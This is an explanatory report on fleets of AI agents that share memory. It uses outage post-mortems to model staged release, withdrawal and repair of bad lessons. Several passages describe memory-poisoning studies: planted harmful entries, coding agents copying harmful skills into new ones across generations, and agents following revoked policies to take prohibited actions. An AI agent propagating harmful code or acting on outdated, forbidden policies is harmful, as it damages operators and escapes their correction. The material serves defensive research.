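A mistake in shared memory can look like several unrelated ones. One developer gets a proposed change that follows the wrong convention, another gets a misleading review comment, and each corrects the problem and moves on. To connect the two, someone has to know which memory entries each agent read. Waymo had every car's records to compare, but a company whose agents use the wrong port may notice only that some tasks took longer.

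Those who do find the cause have little reason to publish it, because the customer would be revealing its own errors and the vendor would be advertising a fault. If 5 percent of such incidents became public, there would be a 60 percent chance of hearing about none of the first ten. MemClaw's access fault became public only because its makers looked for it and wrote about it.

In a June 2026 VentureBeat survey cited by Kerner, 57 percent of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer to missing or inconsistent context. The figure includes agents that lacked information, so it doesn't show how often a shared entry caused the error. Claude Tag and Team Memory became available only in the summer of 2026, and many companies may still be trying them on work where mistakes do little harm.

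Vendors could directly measure how many agents a typical wrong entry misleads and how long it goes uncorrected. Copilot's agents already downvote outdated facts and save corrected ones. If GitHub also recorded which sessions had used each fact before its correction, it could publish both figures.

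## Case reports: central updates that disabled whole fleets

Companies seldom publish accounts of wrong entries in their agents' shared memory, but operators of ordinary software publish reports, called *post-mortems*, when a central update disables their machines. The best of these trace the cause, spread and repair minute by minute. Two of the outages in this section began in systems that learn from the attacks and traffic their machines encounter, then send the results to the whole fleet, although no agent wrote the faulty data in any of the outages.

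### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. A program on each customer's machine, the *sensor*, watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike uses records from these sensors to improve its protection, so what one customer's machine encounters can help protect the others.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New program code gets a *staged release*. It goes to CrowdStrike's own staff first and, if nothing goes wrong, to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, is data that describes suspicious behaviour. It has to keep up with attackers, and CrowdStrike sent it out without those stages.

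In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a template for rules about attacks on *named pipes*, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because all 12 automated test cases and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

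At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The program that checks rules before release approved this rule because it compared it with the 21-field template rather than the 20 values that sensors supplied. On customers' machines, the sensor crashed when it tried to read a 21st value, past the end of the list in memory. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows.

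CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. The update did not affect Mac or Linux machines, or Windows machines that had been offline or had an older sensor. About 8.5 million machines crashed, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), or an average of 109,000 for each minute the update was available. They were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

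Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it but didn't repair the others. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a machine with the bad file could crash again before it downloaded a good one. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports that the remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 percent of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was practically complete.

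### A policy record with blank fields

When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database, which ought to keep a fault in one region from affecting the others. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied policy changes to every region almost instantly.

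Google released code for a new quota check region by region from 29 May 2025, according to its post-mortem, republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The code would crash on a blank field, but it ran only when a policy used the new check. No policy did yet, so two weeks without trouble in every region were no evidence that the code worked.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy with unintended blank fields. Every region had a copy within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

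Engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" for switching it off, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Small regions soon recovered. In some large regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and the region in Iowa took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. Google (2025) lists Gmail, Google Docs and eight other office services as affected by the incident, which lasted about five hours.

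The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### A file that grew too long

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. A machine-learning model scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its *features*, the traits it uses for scoring. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

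On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure. The query that builds a file of features for the company's traffic software did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it returned extra rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The software failed when it loaded the file, and from 11:28 UTC visitors to many websites saw error pages.

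Cloudflare was updating the database gradually as a precaution, which made the fault harder to find. The query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and it repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. They took about two hours to identify the file as the cause. They stopped new files from going out at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30 with an old file in place, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

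Cloudflare was also moving its customers from an old version of the traffic software to a new one. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away many real visitors.

### Data that skipped the checks on code

All three companies released code carefully but data quickly, because data only changes the values that a tested program works with. A new value can still make the program run code that has never run before. CrowdStrike's rule and Google's policy exposed faults in code that had passed through a staged release, because the stages had not tested the part that failed.

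Every machine used the same program to read the data, so one bad value caused a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail for the same reason. The value spread faster than anyone could react. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, a setting reaches 90 percent of its servers in a few seconds. Cloudflare concluded that such speed is often useful but rarely necessary.

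Repairs took longer because they relied on the same systems that had failed. CrowdStrike's customers couldn't download a fix to a machine that wouldn't start. At Cloudflare, security systems blocked engineers from using tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. Cloudflare customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down.

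In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a list of known viruses that caused its software to mistake an essential Windows XP file for a virus. The software removed or isolated the file, and many machines then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so their owners had to repair them by hand.

### What the operators changed

The table shows the main remedies. Google's were still commitments when it published its report, while CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had already carried out most of theirs when they published them.

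| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out data | Releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to receive them | Copies data between regions gradually, with time to detect problems | Releases most settings gradually, with automatic reversal |
| Surviving bad data | Sensor checks the length of the list before reading it | Requests go through if a policy check fails | Software keeps the last good file or lets traffic through |
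| Testing | Tests every new rule, and every field without a wildcard | Keeps new code switched off until engineers enable it | AI reviewers check code against shared rules |

Cloudflare had another outage before it could finish this work. On 5 December 2025, it was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off, using the system that sends settings to every server within seconds. They had never used the off switch on that type of rule, and it triggered an error that had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the error affected 28 percent of its web traffic for about 25 minutes.

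In December, only the old version of the traffic software failed. The new version, written in a different programming language, didn't contain the error, so design diversity protected some customers. In November, however, both versions had gone wrong, each in its own way. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports off switches but points out that every safety feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

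The safety programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand when a customer asked. To make removal safer, engineers automated it with a task that requests a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the request left a value empty, so the server returned a list of all the blocks, and the task began to delete them.

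The task worked through the list piece by piece, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. At that rate, it would have reached all of them in about three and a quarter hours. The tests had missed the fault, but the slow pace limited the damage. Restoring the last blocks took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the first went offline, because the task had also deleted some of their settings.

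Cloudflare finished the programme that spring. Its *Code Orange* (2026) describes backup routes into 18 key services, which more than 200 employees practised using in April. It also describes the Codex, a set of engineering rules that works much like a shared store of lessons. Specialists write up the lessons of an outage as a proposal, colleagues review it, and each approved proposal becomes short rules with a link to the reasons. AI agents check all the company's code against the rules, and a person has to review anything they flag. One rule requires every service to check that the systems it depends on are in the expected state before it uses them.

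The Codex therefore has stricter admission requirements than most agent memories. A wrong rule would still reach every code review at once, but its immediate effect would be needless reviews rather than a network failure.

### A fault that waited three months

Gradual release works only if the fault appears during the release. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around noon on 12 November 2026 and was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). People in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

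Microsoft attributed its Microsoft 365 outage to a code update in a preliminary report, summarised in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). In July, the company had updated the servers that direct traffic to its office services. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months, but under heavy load it made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worst on new machines with many processor cores, and the tests had focused on machines with fewer.

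In November, the chat service Teams switched its traffic to these servers while nearly 14 percent of their capacity was down because of an unrelated fault the day before the outage. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80 percent had stopped responding. AT&T's long-distance telephone network collapsed in a similar way in January 1990, when switches recovering from a fault sent messages that disrupted their neighbours, all of which ran the same software.

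Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly remove a months-old update, so engineers had to write a new update. When servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The slow rollback is a reason to keep the ability to reverse a lesson in a fleet of agents, even after the lesson has been in use for a while.

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told an interviewer that several outages that week happened because companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of such flaws, and administrators have less time to prepare each patch. That may explain some of the outages, but the November rush can't have caused the fault in Microsoft's software, which was introduced in July.

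### How a bad lesson differs from a bad file

A shared lesson can spread as these files did, because it is a small piece of text that many instances read soon after it arrives. The effects of a wrong lesson are less similar to those of a faulty file.

Crashes are noticed quickly. Google's engineers reacted within two minutes, and an automatic test at Cloudflare detected the November fault within three. But an agent that follows a bad lesson usually keeps working, as Cloudflare's old software did when it scored every visitor as zero. The McAfee case is a closer comparison, because its software could read the list but the list was wrong. Similarly, checking the length or format of "Use port 8080" won't show that the invoice service has moved. The operator has to look at results, which takes longer. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in the last car 56 days after the first known case.

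Agents also have some choice about whether to apply a lesson, whereas CrowdStrike's sensor had to apply the rule it received. An instance may never retrieve the bad lesson, or it may find that the port doesn't answer and look for another. The damage will then be smaller than in a crash but patchy, which makes the cause harder to find. Choice helps little if the agent can't check what it reads. The answering agent, for example, almost always repeated a lone false claim from a shared store.

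An agent misled by a bad shared lesson still runs, so it can read the corrected entry at its next lookup. Unlike the 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike's update disabled, it doesn't need a repair visit. But the agent may have written new lessons based on the bad one, and these can remain after the original is corrected. CrowdStrike's machines wrote no new rules based on the faulty one, so deleting a single file fixed each of them.

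Agents can also fail because of faults in the ordinary software they depend on. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that certain requests then overloaded the filter, and customers in the United States and on the worldwide service had high error rates for up to 1 hour 58 minutes. The fault affected every Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI service, so a company that had spread its agents across several of these models as a precaution would have had trouble with all of them. It also affected Google's own customer-support agent.

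### Updates that leave no report

Post-mortems don't show how often fast updates go wrong, because nobody writes one for an update that works. A file sent out every five minutes is sent about 105,000 times a year. If one of those updates causes an outage, the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000, but the operator may still decide that one such outage a year is too many. To decide, it would need to know the benefit of the other updates.

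The benefits of speed are just as hard to see. If a new rule reaches a customer before an attacker does, the attack fails and there is no outage to report. Cloudflare's December change was meant to protect customers from a flaw that attackers already wanted to exploit, and a slower release would have left some customers exposed for longer. The reports measure the damage from fast releases in minutes of outage and number of machines affected, but they don't estimate the harm from waiting.

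The published cases also leave out most successful staged releases. When an operator stops a bad update after it has reached 1 percent of its machines, the public seldom hears about it, so these cases can't show what share of bad updates staged releases catch.

The operators also judge their own remedies. Cloudflare says its new rules would have stopped the November and December faults before release. This is believable, because both were simple coding mistakes that a reviewer can look for once someone has described them. The February fault was different, because the server took an empty value to mean "everything".

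## Models and tests of staged release and withdrawal

After their outages, CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare began releasing data in stages or promised to do so. A fleet of agents can release lessons in stages too.

Suppose a lesson tells agents to resend a payment whenever the payment service times out. Sometimes the first payment has gone through, and the supplier receives the money twice. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 tasks in the earlier fleet of 1,000 instances, which does 20,000 tasks a day.

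### What a partial release can catch

If a lesson does harm with probability q per task, a trial of n tasks includes at least one harm with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 3/q, or 30,000 tasks in this example. The table shows how long that takes. The last column shows the failures that waiting would allow if the lesson on trial is good and would prevent a failure in one task in 10,000.

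| Share of the fleet on trial | Tasks a day | Days for a 95% chance of one harm | Harms a day from a bad lesson | Failures elsewhere that a good lesson would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 150 | 0.02 | 297 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 15 | 0.2 | 27 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

A smaller trial limits the harm done after someone notices a problem, while engineers look for the cause and withdraw the lesson. It doesn't reduce the harm done before then. If people notice the first double payment, only one has happened by that point, however many instances have the lesson. If finding the cause and withdrawing the lesson takes a week, the expected total is 15 double payments after a full release and 2.4 in a 10 percent trial.

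The trial therefore prevents about 13 double payments if the lesson is bad, but results in 27 more ordinary failures if it is good. If one lesson in 100 is bad in this way, the trial is worthwhile only if a double payment does at least about 200 times as much damage as an ordinary failure.

Short trials offer a better trade-off. A one-day trial on 1 percent of the fleet covers 200 tasks, which gives a 95 percent chance of catching a lesson that does harm in 1.5 percent of tasks. After a full release, that lesson would do harm 300 times a day. If the lesson is good, the delay allows about two failures that it would have prevented. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a way to automate staged release for ordinary software. A statistical test monitors the release continuously, and the system widens the release at a speed that depends on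 the results so far and the operator's tolerance for risk.

These figures assume that people can tell which failures the lesson caused. Software companies call the first group to get a change the *canary*, and ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's system checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than a control group. That works well for large effects. If 1 percent of tasks fail anyway, a lesson that doubles the failure rate shows up in a 10 percent trial after about a day. The payment lesson adds one failure every five days to the usual 20 a day. Detecting that from failure counts alone, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, would take about 16 years.

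### Harms that pass the trial

The payment lesson is also hard to catch because the agent correctly reports that the payment succeeded. If people notice only one double payment in ten, the 10 percent trial has to run for 150 days instead of 15, and an average of ten suppliers receive double payments before anyone finds out.

Harm can also appear after the trial has ended. If accountants compare payments with invoices only at the end of the month, a 15-day trial may finish before they check.

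Other lessons do harm only under rare conditions, which a partial release can miss just as SkillClaw's nightly trial can. If a lesson is wrong only for a subsidiary with ten of the 1,000 instances, a random trial group of 10 percent of the fleet has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten, and a group of 1 percent has a 90 percent chance. Running the trial longer on a group that missed them doesn't help, so the operator has to choose a group that includes instances from every subsidiary and department.

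A series of releases can do damage that no single trial detects. If each new version is allowed to be up to one point worse than the last on some task, ten versions can lose ten points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing each candidate's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, not the previous one. Each candidate must also beat the current version on fresh tasks and satisfy rules that no score can override, such as limits on data access, before it goes to a small part of the fleet. Lonkar tested the statistics in simulation but not with a real agent.

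Monitoring has to measure the harm itself wherever possible. Few invoices should have two payments, so counting those that do would expose the payment lesson after one case and shorten the trial from 16 years to 15 days. The operator also has to know which lessons each instance had read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and every tool call with its arguments and result. It also recommends watching for changes in the mix of tool calls, which might reveal an unexpected rise in payments. Someone has to check outcomes again weeks later to detect delayed harm.

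### What a withdrawal has to reach

Suppose the accountants find the double payments and trace them to the lesson. By then, agents have used the lesson in other work. The table shows where the lesson has gone, both in the store and outside it.

| Item | Made from | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A. Trajectory in which sending a payment again seemed to work | An ordinary task | Keep it, with a note on what really happened |
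| B. The lesson about sending payments again | A | Withdraw it |
| C. Skill for closing the month's accounts | B and 12 other trajectories | Withdraw it and rebuild it from the other 12 |
| D. Trajectories of 40 instances that followed B | B | Stop counting them as support for B, and check each for a double payment |
| E. Lesson that the payment service is slow on Mondays | D and the service's own log | Keep it if the log alone supports it |
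| F. Payment script that an agent wrote for a colleague | C | Correct it outside the store |
| G. Sessions that have already read B or C | B and C | End them or send them a correction |
| H. Money that suppliers received twice | D and F | Ask for it back |

Deleting B leaves all the others unchanged. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that revokes beliefs, sets summaries and shared copies aside until it can rebuild them, reverses actions where possible, and records the remaining actions as irreversible. According to *When Evidence Changes* (2026), MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while the beliefs behind them are unconfirmed, which could have prevented double payments during the trial.

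Even withdrawing B itself can fail, because many stores mark an outdated entry as revoked but keep it for the record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with old policies and their replacements. For example, an old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited this. Two systems, one of them with its default filter switched off, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents running on nine models then took the prohibited action in 43.1 percent of trials. Telling them to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When revoked entries were filtered out before the agents saw them, no agent took the prohibited action.

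The filter works only if a revoked policy is marked as revoked. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in ordinary prose, three of the five systems never marked the old policy that way.

### Repairing what came from a bad entry

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that withdraws everything derived from a bad entry. The system first takes all the affected items out of service, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and returns an item only after it passes a check. Six existing memory systems, which don't track which items were derived from which, left 70 to 94 percent of the affected items in use. The new system left none, which follows from its design as long as the provenance record is complete.

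The system restored only 5 to 45 percent of the items it considered for repair, depending on the test, so much useful material stayed out of service. The result also depends heavily on how complete the record of links between items is. When the researchers deleted 1 percent of the links, 17.7 percent of the affected items stayed in use, and when they deleted 5 percent, 61.8 percent did. One missing link can hide everything further along the chain. A list of what an agent read doesn't fully solve this, since *MemShift* (2026) finds that such lists only approximate what an item depends on.

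Other tests start from a task that has already gone wrong. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, created 150 such cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. They then reran the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned. The fourth column of the table combines the two results.

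| Repair | Correct after repair | Failed again, of those | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Trace the fault and redo only the steps that affect the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace the fault and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

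Wang and colleagues favour the second method, which gives the most correct answers at a modest cost. The last method looks better for a fleet, because other instances will use the repaired memory and a fault that returns can mislead them. Outdated facts were the hardest to repair. With the second method, they caused the failure to return in 78 percent of the cases that method had corrected.

*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways to clean a store that contains 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. But no automatic method removed a harmful instruction from an otherwise correct entry without destroying the entry, so a person has to review such entries.

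### Harmful skills that outlive the original

Agents can also preserve a harmful skill by copying it into new ones. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write a new skill after each task, using similar skills from a library as examples. The library held 232 ordinary skills and eight harmful ones, which the agents could read but not run. Agents on six models still copied the harmful part into new skills in 20 to 42 percent of 153 tasks. The researchers ran everything in a sealed environment with fake data.

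They then repeated the tasks for five more rounds. After each round, newly written skills replaced half of the library, not counting the planted ones. In one version of the experiment, the researchers removed the eight originals after the first round. What happened next varied sharply by model:

- With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a harmful skill rose to 68 percent.
- With Gemma 4, it rose by about five points to 29.4 percent.
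- With Devstral, it held steady.
- With GPT-OSS, it declined slowly.
- With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, it fell back to the baseline at once.

DeepSeek had copied harmful skills more often than any other model, so a tendency to copy doesn't explain these differences. Its new skills were so specific that they weren't retrieved in later tasks. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote general skills, which kept turning up in unrelated tasks. The generality that makes a skill useful to a fleet therefore also helps a harmful skill persist.

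Wu and colleagues compare the spread of harmful skills to an epidemic. If six tasks per round retrieve each harmful skill, agents copy it in half of those tasks, and half of the copies enter the library, each harmful skill produces 1.5 new ones per round and the number grows. If only one task retrieves it, it produces 0.25, and the harmful skills soon die out. The model is a rough guide, since it wrongly predicted that the harmful skills would persist with DeepSeek.

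Replacing the library faster made the problem worse. In a test with DeepSeek, apparently with the originals still in place, the rate never grew when new skills replaced 25 percent of the library each round. It levelled off at about 53 percent when they replaced half, and had reached 60 percent and was still rising when they replaced three quarters. The agents produced the replacements themselves, so rapid turnover added more copies instead of removing them.

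The agents in this experiment wrote a skill after every task, which gave the harmful code more chances to spread than it would have in a fleet that writes skills less often. Four lines of instructions against copying such material were enough to reduce the rate to at most 6.7 percent across all tests. Wu and colleagues also propose quarantining new skills until a trusted reviewer signs them. That would stop the copying from one generation to the next, but other agents would have to wait for the review before using a discovery.

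### Returning to an earlier version

A versioned library keeps every state, so an operator can return to an earlier one. *SkillVine* (2026) describes a library where new edits can start from any past version. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), old versions stay on disk for inspection, but the software loads only the latest. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that rollback requires an explicit record of which version replaced which.

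Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, followed such a library in use. Agents repeated sets of desktop tasks for up to 40 rounds, and the system saved each edit to a skill as a separate version. It also recorded which task each skill came from and which later tasks retrieved it. In an image editor, 43.3 percent of retrievals were of skills from another task, so an operator who withdraws a skill needs to check more than the task that produced it.

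The record also showed useless edits. Agents kept revising a skill for making a picture's background transparent, but completed that task in only 2 of 35 rounds. The system had no automatic rollback. Hu and colleagues also caution that retrieving a skill doesn't prove it influenced the agent, which may read the skill and ignore it. The operator can therefore use the log to find tasks to check, but not to determine which ones were damaged.

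Restoring an old version of a skill also discards the good edits made since. If a bad edit entered the skill 20 nights ago and the evolver has made a good edit every night since, restoring the version before the bad edit loses 20 good edits. Removing only the bad edit keeps them, but some may depend on the removed edit, so the operator has to test the result as a new version.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares rollback with a check before release, using a robot system given deliberately worsened skills. One arrangement tested each skill before use, and deployed performance did not drop. Another released every skill and restored the old one if performance fell more than 15 percent below its recent level, so the robot had to perform badly before the old skill was restored. A threshold like that would never trigger a rollback of the payment lesson.

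### What has run on live systems

None of these tests of release, withdrawal or repair used a live fleet of language-model agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any rollback, and found none that reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. The repair experiments now provide some of these figures, but only from benchmarks.

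*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) describes a production system that puts a changed rule into service only after regression tests, and keeps old versions so that engineers can restore them. Its rules determine when to offer a skill to an agent, so they aren't lessons from experience. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) tests staged release for robots and other physical agents, including an automatic return to the old version after a crash, but the tests run in software. GitHub's live comparisons covered Copilot Memory as a whole, not the release of individual facts.

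Evidence from live use of staged release comes mainly from ordinary software and vehicles. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary should catch bad releases with high confidence and let good ones through without false alarms. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports the navigation service Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. However, Waze's users notice many faults in the app immediately. It would be harder to catch a lesson that causes agents to pay suppliers twice without an obvious error.
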